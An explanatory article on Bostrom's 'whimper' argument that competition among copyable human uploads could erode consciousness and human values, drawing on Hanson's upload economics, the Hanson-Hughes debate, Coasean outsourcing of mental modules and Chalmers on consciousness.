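# Competitive evolution of uploads: the early argument that selection could remove consciousness and human values without a takeover

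## What is a "whimper", and where did this argument come from?

The competitive evolution of uploads is a scenario from the study of existential risks, which are threats to humanity as a whole. An upload is a human mind copied from a brain and run as software. In papers he drafted from 2001 onwards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if people could copy, edit and take apart such minds, ordinary competition might slowly favour types that feel nothing, or that feel but enjoy nothing. The resulting civilization could be rich, peaceful and still growing, yet contain nobody whose life matters. This could happen without a tyrant or hostile machine seizing power.

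In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes the extreme case as, in a sense, an "uninhabited society", with abundant wealth and technology but nobody to benefit from them. He objects that this society lacks even conscious machines, whose welfare would matter morally. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans as such, because he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

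Uploading was hypothetical when he wrote. In the procedure he sketches, technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software assembles the scans into a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strengths of those connections. A sufficiently large computer then runs the map, using models of how the basic elements behave. Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, had already explained in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) why this might work even if nobody yet understood intelligence well enough to program it. He compared uploading to moving a program onto a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she understands the language it is written in. For a brain, the behaviour of small units such as synapses or single cells is the equivalent of that language.

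Bostrom (2002) stipulates in *Existential Risks* that a successful upload keeps the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Hanson is more cautious, saying that the upload must act as if it feels, so many people will believe that it does. The minds in Bostrom's scenario therefore start out conscious, and the danger is what they may lose later through competition with one another.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

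Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity. Bostrom counts not only death but also a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for an individual, because the sentence destroys the prisoner's chance of the life he or she hoped for. Similarly, he defines a risk as existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or sharply and permanently reduce what that life could become. Existential disasters can therefore include ones in which intelligent life continues, and even prospers by its own economic measures.

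He then divides existential disasters into four classes. Their names were inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, caused by an accident or a deliberate act. His examples include nuclear war and an engineered virus. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, his word for a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours. This might happen if civilization collapsed after burning its easily reached coal and oil. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity develops, but it realizes only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.

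A whimper is a scenario in which a posthuman civilization arises but then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only as a minuscule fraction of what could have been. The eventual exhaustion of the universe's usable energy doesn't count, since by then humanity could have realized a good part of its potential.

Uploads appear in two of these classes, shrieks and whimpers. In the shriek version, uploads arrive before human-level AI, and one upload finds ways to make itself smarter. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself, and if this process accelerates quickly enough, the upload reaches superhuman intelligence while everyone else stays at roughly the human level. It can then invent what it likes, prevent others from uploading, and remake the world to suit itself. The future is impoverished because it reflects one egoist's preferences.

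In the whimper version, no competitor becomes dominant. Many uploads compete, each adapts a little to stay in business, and the outcome may match no one's preferences. This is harder to notice and resist than a takeover, because there is no culprit to remove and there may be no single moment when the disaster happens. Bostrom thinks the process could be slow, but he denies that this makes it a problem for later generations. Once it has started, it may be difficult or impossible to stop, so the only feasible defence may be to prevent it from starting.

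Bostrom lists the whimpers roughly in order of probability, with evolutionary erosion first, and says that erosion should weigh heavily in long-term strategy. He gives no separate probability for it. The paper's well-known figure, that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 percent, covers all four classes of risk together.

### Forerunners and dates

Several parts of the argument existed before 2001. Bostrom cites Hanson on the economics of uploading. For speculation about the future ecology of minds, he cites Hans Moravec's books *Mind Children* and *Robot*, Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, and a manuscript by Alexander Chislenko. Vikoulov quotes a passage in which Chislenko foresaw a community of distributed "infomorphs".

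Hanson linked copying to selection. Human values have changed slowly under Darwinian pressure because human generations are long. Uploads could copy themselves as fast as factories could supply the hardware, and a copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits a parent's. Hanson argued that selection on values would therefore become a powerful force in history again, and would remove spending on "frills" that did not pay for themselves in long-term productivity. He was cheerful about the result, since he expected total wealth to rise and thought that almost everyone could come out ahead with sensible institutions. He found it particularly hard to see past the point where people learn to merge copies or split off "partials" of minds, so his forecast stops there, and Bostrom's most disturbing scenario starts from that point.

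Moravec, a roboticist, had already looked past that point. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) imagines human minds in a computer network, where they must earn their memory space and computing time in something like a free market alongside artificial intelligences. The humans compete badly because their simulated bodies encumber them, like someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. They drop the simulated body to save costs, and then feel tempted to replace their innermost mental processes, bit by bit, with programs they buy from the AIs, until the result is no longer human in any sense. This is very nearly Bostrom's mechanism. Moravec credits the final product with wonderful clarity of thought and breadth of understanding, but does not raise the possibility that it has no experiences. Bostrom asked whether anything of value would be left at the end of such a process, and classed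 an outcome where nothing was left as an existential disaster, alongside nuclear war.

Bostrom set out the argument in two papers between 2001 and 2004, though people often cite it to a single year. He presented an early version of the existential risk paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and a draft of the evolution paper circulated in May. The existential risk paper came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002, when Bostrom was at Yale, with an appendix that outlines the evolution paper. The evolution paper took longer. In a message that Wilson (2004) quotes in a post of 1 October 2004 to SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI, Bostrom says he has finally completed a half-written essay that he has had since 2001. It appeared that year as a chapter in *Death and Anti-Death*, a collection edited by Charles Tandy.

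The version on his website, which most readers now use, is later still. It lists a 2009 republication as forthcoming and cites works from as late as 2009, so it cannot be the 2004 text word for word. The 2002 outline uses the word "hobbyists" for agents who spend part of their resources on things that bring no return. The online paper mostly calls them eudaemonic agents, meaning agents that keep consciousness and spend something on what is worth doing for its own sake, though the older word survives in a few places. The basic argument therefore dates securely to 2002, but a particular phrase or footnote in the online text may be up to seven years newer.

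In the SL4 thread, Wilson welcomed the essay and went further than Bostrom, claiming that a mind built around subjective experience would always be less efficient than a perfectly rational one. Sebastian Hagen wrote that turning himself into an all-work-and-no-fun mind might well be among the first things he did after uploading. His comment is little evidence of what most people would do, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few such volunteers, provided they multiply faster than everyone else.

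### The eleven-link chain

The 2002 appendix sets out the argument in eleven numbered links. Bostrom describes it as "something like a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments" and says he does not intend it as a rigorous proof. In the first link, he warns against assuming that evolution always leads to progress. The other ten reduce to four steps, each with an open question.

1. Human evolution is slow mainly because human reproduction is slow, with at least a decade and a half between generations. Uploads and machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly, given the resources. They could also foresee some competitive pressures and modify themselves in advance, instead of waiting to lose. How fast would such a population evolve, and what would become of its standard of living?

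2. The activities we value may not be the ones with the highest economic value in a posthuman world. Agents with hobbies would then be at a disadvantage, and the activities that did pay might involve no consciousness at all. How could conscious minds compete themselves out of consciousness? And if they kept it, could they still lose everything that makes it worth having?

3. A type can lose ground in two ways. Its share of all resources can shrink while its own holdings stay intact, or the holdings themselves can dwindle until the type dies out. Nearly perfect property rights would spare the hobbyists extinction; without them, extinction is the thing to fear. How good would the protection be, and is a shrinking share already a disaster?

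4. Society could change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing the non-hobbyists. But a society that did this would fall behind any rival that did not, so the policy may need a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Does the remedy really require that much?

The first step concerns only the speed of evolution, and a population that evolves quickly might evolve towards something splendid. The reason to expect a bad outcome comes entirely from the second step, which the 2002 text presents as little more than a possibility. Bostrom himself notes that play evolved in humans and other primates, presumably because it was adaptive, so selection can produce things that we value. He replies that nothing guarantees that what is adaptive will continue to coincide with what we value. That is fair, but it does not tell us how likely the coincidence is to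 end. He concludes, with the same caution, that an evolutionary whimper may result if no singleton forms and if future selection does not favour the dispositions behind the activities we find valuable.

The first step of the outline groups "uploads and machine intelligences" together, as if the difference hardly mattered. If AI comes before uploads, it becomes important to know whether the argument needs uploads at all, or only minds that are easy to copy.

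### The Panglossian view

The 2004 paper argues against the Panglossian view, whose name recalls the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. This view holds that evolution's record so far gives us good reason to expect more progress. That record is impressive. Unconscious replicators gave rise to creatures with minds, language and reason, and in the past few centuries cultural and technological development has brought longer lives and far greater productivity to billions of people.

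Bostrom has two replies. The past progress may have been luck, and even if it was close to inevitable, it may not continue.

The case for luck rests on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only certain outcomes leave anyone around to observe them. Suppose that on 99.9 percent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before producing anyone able to wonder about its origins. Observers on the remaining planets would look back on an unbroken history of success leading up to themselves, just as we do. They would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded. Our own past is therefore about equally likely under both hypotheses (the likelihood ratio is close to one), and observing it should leave the odds between them roughly unchanged.

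Bostrom notes in the earlier paper that this reasoning holds only if there are enough Earth-like planets to make it very likely that some of them produce observers. It also applies only to the fact that evolution succeeded, and some details of the record, such as how long each evolutionary step took, might still carry information. He concedes that the theory of such inferences was incomplete, particularly about which observers we should compare ourselves with.

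The selection effect is also limited because it applies mainly to the long development from replicators to reasoning beings. It is a much weaker objection to optimism based on the last three hundred years of progress, because people capable of asking about their origins existed before that progress and would have gone on existing without it. An optimist who relies on the record since 1700 can therefore accept most of the point about planets and remain optimistic. Bostrom needs his other reply to answer that optimist, and the rest of the paper is about that reply.

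Bostrom makes his task harder by ruling out catastrophe and any return to simpler forms of life. In his scenarios, complexity, intelligence and organization all keep increasing, which is why he calls them "upward". The Panglossian assumes that value will rise along with these things, as it seems to have done so far. If Bostrom can describe a believable future in which they keep rising and value does not, the past correlation no longer justifies confidence, even if the upward trend itself is as reliable as gravity.

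Bostrom recommends agnosticism about whether the whimper will happen, saying that we have no strong reason for or against assuming that the bad course is the default. A critic can agree with him that the scenario is unproven, but to disagree would need positive grounds for expecting selection among copyable minds to preserve consciousness and enjoyment. Bostrom also accepts that agnosticism is a weak basis for action. Even if the bad course were the default and only a singleton could avert it, he writes, which policies to promote now would remain a separate question, since a singleton might itself become a permanent global tyranny.

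## Why would minds that can be copied evolve fast and live at subsistence?

Hanson's 1994 essay assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI, so skilled human thought is still scarce and well paid. His main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for more people like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living. Since the copy would already be a trained lawyer, that depends largely on whether a lawyer's wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

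If wages are well above what a copy needs to subsist, she can borrow the price of her hardware and repay it out of her earnings, so nobody has to give it to her. Copying people then becomes an ordinary investment, and investors will keep making it as long as it is profitable.

Suppose a contract lawyer earns 100 a day and an upload costs 1 a day to run, including electricity and the repayments on her computer. The first copy earns 99 a day more than she costs. As more copies compete for the same clients the wage falls, but even at 2 a day a new copy earns twice her cost. Copying stops only when the wage is close to 1, a subsistence income that just covers the cost of staying in existence. A biological lawyer who needs 40 a day for food and rent will have left the profession long before that. If clients spend a fixed total on contract law, 10,000 lawyers become a million, each earning a hundredth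 of the old wage. Hanson expects a large fraction of them to be copies of one person.

Hanson concedes that most uploads might refuse to take part. The argument still holds if only a small minority accept, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages high. If no upload has been trained in a trade, investors would lend a copy the money to learn it, so wages in that trade would fall later and more slowly.

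Hanson suggests that wages might stop falling at a limit set by values, when hardly any capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. Few people today would work for bare survival, so if values stayed as they are, wages would settle somewhat above subsistence. But uploads who will work for 5 a day get copied when others hold out for 20, and their copies share their willingness. Each round of copying therefore lowers the values limit, until wages approach subsistence.

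Hanson expects selection to favour whichever lineage earns the highest long-run return on everything it invests in, including leisure. An upload who made copies simply because she liked having them around would be numerous for a while and then fall behind. But Hanson does not predict that uploads will become as poor as possible, since one who worked better after an hour's rest would keep taking it. Subsistence can therefore include more than electricity, as long as the extras earn back what they cost.

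### Why human incomes have escaped this so far

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that rising wages would lead workers to have more surviving children, whose competition for work would push wages down again. Since then most people have become much richer. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) puts population growth at just over 1 percent a year and economic growth at about 3 percent a year over the previous three decades. At those rates average income doubles about every 35 years.

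Bostrom attributes this escape to two limits on population growth. The first is that people do not try to have as many descendants as they could. A man trying to do so would donate as much sperm as possible to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Evolution gave our ancestors a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which were enough to produce descendants before contraception. It did not give most of us much desire for descendants as such. Bostrom calls this an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that our inherited desires no longer fit our environment. If technology and society stayed as they are, he expects people would eventually evolve a direct wish for many children or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might produce the same result sooner.

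The second brake is that humans reproduce slowly, which also slows the removal of the first. Bostrom's example of a culture that favours large families is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women have had nine children on average. Suppose one person in a million belonged to such a group, all the children stayed in it, and everyone else exactly replaced themselves. The group would multiply by 4.5 each generation and take a little over nine generations, or more than two centuries, to equal the rest of the population. In reality many Hutterites leave, so it would take longer. An upload lineage that started with the same share and doubled every day, while the rest of the population stayed constant, would take twenty days.

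Uploads can reproduce much faster than humans because a copy needs no pregnancy, childhood or schooling. Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of an upload population at days or less. Even if many uploads don't want copies, those who do soon make up most of the population through the selection that Hanson described.

A population that doubles daily grows by a factor of 2^30, about 1.07 billion, in thirty days. Even if output doubled in that month, far faster than any economy has ever grown, income per head would fall by a factor of 2^29, about 537 million. A real population would run out of money for hardware before then. If income per head starts at 100 and each member costs 1 to run, this would happen within a week.

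Settling space would not change this. Bostrom notes that even if we expanded in all directions at the speed of light, our resources would grow only polynomially. The volume we controlled would grow as the cube of the time elapsed, so it would increase eightfold between year 100 and year 200. A population that doubled only once a year would grow by a factor of about 10^30 over the same period.

By the same arithmetic, a government cannot guarantee every upload an income for long if copying is free and unlimited. Suppose it promises each upload 1 a day and has a million a day to spend. If one upload and her copies double in number every day, they exhaust the budget on the twentieth day. A budget a thousand times larger would last only ten days longer. Bostrom concludes that such a welfare programme would go bankrupt very quickly even with extremely fast economic growth.

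Daily doubling is an upper bound, though, because every copy needs a computer. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that manufacturers can expand the supply of hardware quickly only as long as the hardware's output covers the cost of making it. This doesn't change the end point of Bostrom's argument, but reaching it could take much longer.

### How fast would wages fall?

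Hanson tried to answer this with a formal model. He announced a first version to a mailing list in September 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and a fuller account is *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He starts from a standard equation for economic output,

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. His one unusual step is to let labour be the sum of human workers and machine workers, who may be uploads or AIs.

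At first machine workers cost too much for anyone to buy. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person, as they have done historically. Once machine workers are cheap enough, investors buy them until one more machine worker is worth no more than one more ordinary computer. From then on the wage is

wage = (r + d) × P,

where P is the price of the computer that a worker needs, r is the interest rate and d is the yearly rate at which that price is falling. The right-hand side is what it costs to own the computer for a year: the interest on the purchase plus the loss in its value. This is the lawyer's argument in general form, since competition pushes the wage down to the cost of the hardware.

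Hanson then chose figures that he considered conservative, with computer prices halving every two years. With these figures, economic growth jumps from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Wages fall with computer prices, halving every two years. The same figures imply that the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, faster than output, so consumption per mind keeps falling even as the economy grows.

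In this model wages take years to collapse, whereas Bostrom wrote that the change could happen almost instantaneously. The difference depends on whether hardware is already cheap when the first machine worker arrives. In the growth model hardware is the obstacle, so investors buy the first machine workers when they are barely profitable, and wages then fall gradually with hardware prices. In the 1994 essay powerful computers exist before anyone can upload a brain. If scanning is the last technology to arrive, hardware may already cost a hundredth of a lawyer's wage, and competition will push wages down to the cost of hardware as fast as factories and employers can manage. Hanson similarly argued against delaying uploads, because the longer politicians held them back, the more mature the supporting technology would be and the more sudden the change.

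### Changing before the competition arrives

Bostrom's 2002 outline allowed for uploads that change themselves in anticipation of competition. An upload who expects to lose her clients in a year to someone who never wants an evening off can remove her own desire for evenings off now. Bostrom's later paper extends the point to whole societies. Those that spend resources on worthwhile but unprofitable activities might expect to lose to rivals that do not, and so cut back before that happens. Effects that would otherwise take many generations of competition could then appear immediately.

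Hanson had described a similar shortcut through lenders. Investors who want their loans repaid will first look for, and pay to copy, the few capable people who are already willing to live hard lives or whose values are easy to change. They could also test drugs or even torture on an upload, restarting her from an identical state after each trial until they found something that made her more willing. Hanson does not advocate this and suspects that ordinary human variety would supply enough willing workers without it, but he thinks someone would do it if it worked.

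Anticipation is the less certain of the two shortcuts. A lender gains by choosing pliable workers whether or not the workers approve. But an upload has to decide that staying in business is worth giving up her evenings, and some would choose to live well until their savings ran out. Foresight can also lead people to agree on limits before the competition begins. Bostrom accordingly says only that societies "may decide" to cut back. Still, those who refuse to adapt lose the market to those who adapt, so the result is much the same as if everyone had adapted, but it comes later.

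### Hanson's dispute with Hughes

In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in 2006 and answered it on a transhumanist mailing list. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007).

Hughes accused Hanson of looking forward to a future in which most humans had no work and a successful few ruled over masses of uploads who worked for just enough to pay for their electricity and disk space. He also accused Hanson of dismissing redistribution and treating economic growth as the only measure of success. Hanson accepted that his scenario implied unemployment for most humans, very low wages for uploads and strong selection among them. He denied that he had predicted a ruling elite, rejected redistribution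 or celebrated the bad parts. He explained that economists normally begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the easiest to analyse and gives them a baseline for comparing policies.

The 1994 essay mostly supports Hanson. It contains no ruling class of rich uploads, and it recommends taxing uploads and their copies to compensate people who would otherwise lose. But Hughes's reading has some basis in the text. The essay mentions that strong social hierarchies might develop, with some uploads like gods compared to others, and it presents the tax as what politicians should do if voters force them to act. Hanson allowed in a later post, *Disagreement Case Study*, that his writing might carry a subtext he was not aware of.

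Hughes and Hanson disagreed more about what to do. Hughes wanted a basic income, limits on copying and a slower transition. He argued that limiting copies was not unjust, because people who do not yet exist have no rights. He also proposed labour laws for uploads, such as requiring each to keep at least 30 percent of her computing time for unpaid personal enrichment. When Hughes called for redistribution from rich to poor, Hanson asked who the poor were. A family of a million copies might be the richest on Earth while each member had almost nothing. A biological human might have far more money than an upload and still be unable to afford food. Hughes admitted he had no settled answer, and suggested that a legislature might need one house to represent personalities and another to represent bodies.

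Hanson's main argument against high legal wages was that they would be hard to enforce. Suppose running an upload costs 1 dollar a year and the legal minimum wage is 100 dollars a year. An upload named John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him a million dollars a year, but he could secretly make and run 10,000 copies of himself for 10,000 dollars a year plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to examine every computer that could run an upload efficiently. Governments would also have to prevent any country from becoming a "free wage zone", which would require global governance. Hughes agreed on that last point.

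Hanson guessed that regulation could not push upload wages above about ten times their unregulated level, say from $1 a year to $10. He presented this as proof that wages would remain very low by today's standards, and in dollars they would. But if $1 a year pays for an upload's existence, one who earns $10 can spend nine-tenths of her income on whatever she likes. Hughes's 30 percent rule would raise the cost of an hour's work by only about 43 percent, so John Smith would have much less to gain by cheating. If Hanson's guess is right, imperfect enforcement might preserve a good deal of what selection would otherwise remove, though even modest protection would need nearly worldwide coverage.

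### Why Hanson thinks the outcome may be acceptable

Hanson expects total wealth to rise because uploads multiply the economy's most valuable resource, skilled labour. People who own part of the economy could gain even as their wages disappeared. Someone who earns 100 a day from work and 20 from investments would go from 120 a day to 201 if her investment income grew tenfold with the economy and her wage fell to 1. Many uploads would be working to repay the loans that paid for their creation, and she could own shares in the firms that made those loans. In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan restated Hanson's forecast as saying that humans would go on living well above subsistence, while the machines that vastly outnumbered them would not.

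Her neighbour who owns nothing sees their income fall from 100 a day to 1, which is too little to feed a biological human. Hanson therefore advised people to diversify their assets, and recommended taxing uploads rather than banning them. He admitted that political systems have often failed to reach such bargains even when everyone could gain.

Hanson compared uploads to parents, who accept a poorer life in exchange for having children. An upload who copies herself a thousand times apparently prefers a thousand modest lives to one comfortable one. In the debate he went further and said that creating someone whose life is worth living is a good act, so a policy that keeps wages high by preventing vast numbers of uploads from existing has a serious moral downside. Hughes recognized this as close to the repugnant conclusion in philosophy, which holds that a huge population of people whose lives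 are barely worth living can be better than a small population of very happy ones. Hanson replied that it had never seemed repugnant to him. He has kept to this general position, and in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* he criticizes people who see little value in minds at subsistence and want strict limits on reproduction to prevent selection.

This defence assumes that the lives are worth living, and the comparison with parents only weakly supports that assumption. No lender chose a parent's values for their compatibility with poverty. If selection fills the world with minds that accept any conditions, their acceptance is weaker evidence that the conditions are good. Hanson's defence also requires these minds to have experiences, since an unconscious worker gains nothing from existing. The lightly regulated case therefore supports his conclusion only if competition preserves both consciousness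 and some enjoyment, which Bostrom doubted.

### What could hold wages up?

Instead of policing wages, a society might try to make copying less attractive. The novelist David Brin, whose comments appear alongside those of Hanson and Hughes, compared the upload economy to a simple ocean, where the best strategy is to release as many offspring as possible. He suggested taxing rapid reproduction, or designing a more complex environment, like dry land, where a few carefully raised offspring would do better. The second idea seems hard to apply to uploads, because someone who has raised one excellent adult can immediately copy her.

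In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expects much the same wages whether machine workers are illegal, enslaved, free but liable to eviction if they miss the rent, or free but in debt. The owner, lender or upload who decides about copying gains from another copy as long as the wage exceeds the cost. Ownership does determine who collects the difference between wage and cost while wages are still falling, and whether an upload has any income besides her wage. An upload with savings can live comfortably on the returns. But each time she makes a copy, she must share her savings with it or send it out with none, so the largest families of copies will tend to live on wages alone.

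A family that controlled a rare skill might limit its own numbers. Hanson compares this to software, which companies sell for much more than the cost of another copy so they can recover their development costs. Some families might centralize decisions about copying for the same reason. They could keep their prices high until a rival learned the skill or a thief stole a copy, since one stolen upload could become millions of illegal workers.

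The variety of human work would also slow the fall in wages. Hanson acknowledges that people learn most jobs by working beside others, which takes time, and that a thousand copies of one person may be less creative than a thousand different people. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. In the growth model, Hanson assumes that jobs complement one another, so when machines do some of them better, the remaining human jobs become more valuable. Some customers might always pay extra for a human waiter or nurse, and if such work kept a fixed share of the economy, human wages could keep rising. That would help biological humans but not uploads, who would be competing with their own copies in every job they could do. Wages would fall separately for each skill, and for some skills the fall might start late, but copying a single trained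 upload is enough to start it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful result for humans in a model economy where computers can do every job if given enough computing power. Wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a worker's skill, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Yet average wages end up no lower than before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could withdraw and produce for themselves as before, and the economy would gain. The proof fails if production also needs land, energy or other resources in limited supply, because those workers would then have to compete with the AI economy for them, though Restrepo expects AI to help expand such supplies.

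The same rule gives Hanson's answer when applied to an upload. Reproducing an upload's work takes the computing power she runs on, so a wage equal to the value of that computing power covers her costs and leaves nothing over. If a smaller program could do the same work with less computing power, her wage would fall below her costs.

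## How could minds outsource themselves until nobody is conscious?

An upload whose wage has fallen below her running costs must cut those costs or go out of business. In the scenario Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads cut them by replacing parts of their minds with services they buy from others.

The scenario begins when a few people upload and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and AI then advance until engineers can isolate modules, separable parts of a mind that each do one job, and connect them to modules from other people's uploads. Modules from different people may need training before they can communicate. A module that follows a common standard can work with many partners, so it is worth more, which encourages sellers to adopt the standard. If several standards survive, some modules can specialize in translating between them.

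Hanson's contract lawyer could now buy arithmetic whenever she does her accounts, instead of maintaining the skill all year. Next she could hire a language module to put her thoughts into words. Finally she could hand her life decisions to a certified executive module, which would scan her goals and manage her assets to fulfil them. Each purchase saves her money and none seems to end her existence, but after the last one it is hard to name anything she still does herself.

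Some uploads would rather keep their own mental functions than outsource them. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow vegetables or knit cardigans that they could buy more cheaply. A human gardener can afford expensive carrots because her salary exceeds her needs. Uploads on a subsistence income have no money to spare, so the hobbyists are outcompeted. The survivors might be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or complexes about as large as a human mind but with a very different design. If none of them is conscious, they make up what Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society".

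That conclusion depends on four claims, any of which could be false: engineers can split minds into parts that people can trade, the split minds are more efficient than whole minds of roughly human size, the resulting complexes lack consciousness, and only conscious beings have welfare that matters.

### When is it cheaper to buy a function?

Suppose a mind has ten functions that each cost 10 units per cycle to run, and it earns 100 units per cycle, just enough to cover its costs. If an upload replaces one function with an outside module that costs 7 units, her total cost falls to 97. If she spends the 3 units she saves on copies of herself, and her copies do the same, her lineage grows by a factor of 100/97 every cycle, while the lineage of a rival who keeps all ten functions stays the same size. After 100 cycles there are about 21 outsourcers for every rival, and after 200 there are about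 440. If competition pushes earnings down to 97, the outsourcers stop multiplying, but the rivals can no longer cover their costs and start to die out.

But buying also takes work. The outsourcer has to send the module a question it can process, check the answer and pay the bill. If this coordination takes 2 units, her net saving is 1, and her lead after 100 cycles shrinks from 21-fold to less than threefold. If it takes 3, she has no lead. If it takes 4, she is less efficient than her rivals, and after 100 cycles there are only 37 outsourcers for every 100 rivals.

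The economist Ronald Coase used this kind of comparison in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) to explain why firms exist. A carmaker could buy every hour of work from independent contractors, but Coase argued that using a market has its own costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts. These are now known as transaction costs. A firm does a job itself when organizing the work internally costs less than buying it, and it stops expanding when the two costs are equal. Bostrom names Coase's article as the classic work on the economics behind his scenario, but does not apply it himself.

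If we treat a mind as a firm and its functions as departments, arithmetic is an obvious function to outsource. The mind sends out two numbers, gets one back, and can easily check the answer. Decisions about the lawyer's life are much harder to outsource, because an executive module needs access to most of what she wants and remembers, and she can hardly check its choices without making them herself. She might not notice if it favoured its maker's interests over hers, which is presumably why Bostrom imagines that someone has certified it. Outsourcing may therefore proceed in roughly the order he describes but stop before the last step.

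Cheaper communication wouldn't necessarily favor outsourcing, either. If a module is software, the lawyer might buy a copy, install it permanently, and remain a whole mind with one new part. The market would then be less fragmented than Bostrom imagines, but she would still have replaced a piece of herself with something designed only to do its job cheaply.

### Can a mind come apart?

There is some evidence that brains can learn to work with new parts. Sotala and Valpola (2012) give several examples in *Coalescing Minds*, a paper on how people might join their brains to an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer. Mice born with an added gene for a primate eye pigment develop primate-like colour vision because their brains learn to make sense of the new signals. Rats with electrodes in the motor and visual areas learned to adjust the output of one area in response to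 feedback delivered to the other.

Sotala and Valpola expect a brain and an exocortex to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to grow together. Uploads could shorten this by training one copy and duplicating the result. Sotala and Valpola, citing Shulman, add that uploads who don't mind being deleted could solve many technical problems by trial and error, since experimenters could modify many copies, keep the ones that worked and delete the others.

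But a brain that can learn to use a new input may have no part that anyone could remove and sell. A lawyer who drafts a good contract uses her memory of similar cases and her sense of what the client fears, as well as her command of grammar. A language module might be of little use to another lawyer without that knowledge, but including it would mean copying a large part of the original lawyer, and perhaps of her consciousness.

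Bostrom raises a similar doubt. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module. Standardization would then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient unit would be about as large as a human mind. He replies that we have no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or connect to other brains with fast, high-capacity links. Without those limits, a different design may be best. His reply is a good reason not to assume that whole minds would survive competition, but he doesn't estimate the cost of coordination between modules, and the worked example shows that the result depends on that cost.

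If functions have to fit one another, partial outsourcing may also fail where complete outsourcing succeeds. The ten functions in the example form 45 pairs. Suppose a pair works together for free inside one mind but costs half a unit when its members come from different suppliers. Buying one function saves 3 units but disrupts nine pairs, at a cost of 4.5, so the buyer loses 1.5 units. She would break even at seven functions. Buying all ten from different suppliers saves 30 units and costs 22.5, which leaves her 7.5 units ahead. Attempts to outsource a few functions would keep failing, and whole minds might look secure for a long time, until someone assembled a complete competitor from bought parts. Those parts could come from AIs as well as uploads.

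### Would replacing parts preserve consciousness?

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) asks whether an upload would be conscious at all. Biological theorists hold that only living systems can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He admits we have no idea how silicon could produce experience, but says we have no idea how neurons do it either.

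In his main argument, Chalmers imagines replacing someone's brain one neuron at a time. Each artificial part responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves as before and still says she is conscious. Her experience could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain. If it vanished when a certain component was replaced, we could repeat the experiment with smaller components. Eventually, either the change would become gradual, or replacing a single neuron or something even smaller would take her from a full mental life to none. Chalmers finds the second possibility extremely unlikely. If her experience faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that her colour vision was normal. She would then be badly wrong about her own experience, although nothing in her mind was malfunctioning. Chalmers concludes that her experience would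 most plausibly remain throughout.

He therefore calls consciousness an "organizational invariant", meaning that any two systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same conscious states. Wetness isn't an organizational invariant, because a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do. It also relies on what seems plausible, so someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can accept the strange consequences and say that the person would be wrong about her own experience.

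Even if Chalmers is right, his principle implies only that an exact functional copy of a brain keeps its consciousness. The lawyer who buys arithmetic wants the answer for less money, not an exact copy of her old arithmetic with its hesitations, half-remembered tables and effects on her mood. The new module therefore changes how her mind is organized, and Chalmers's principle no longer applies.

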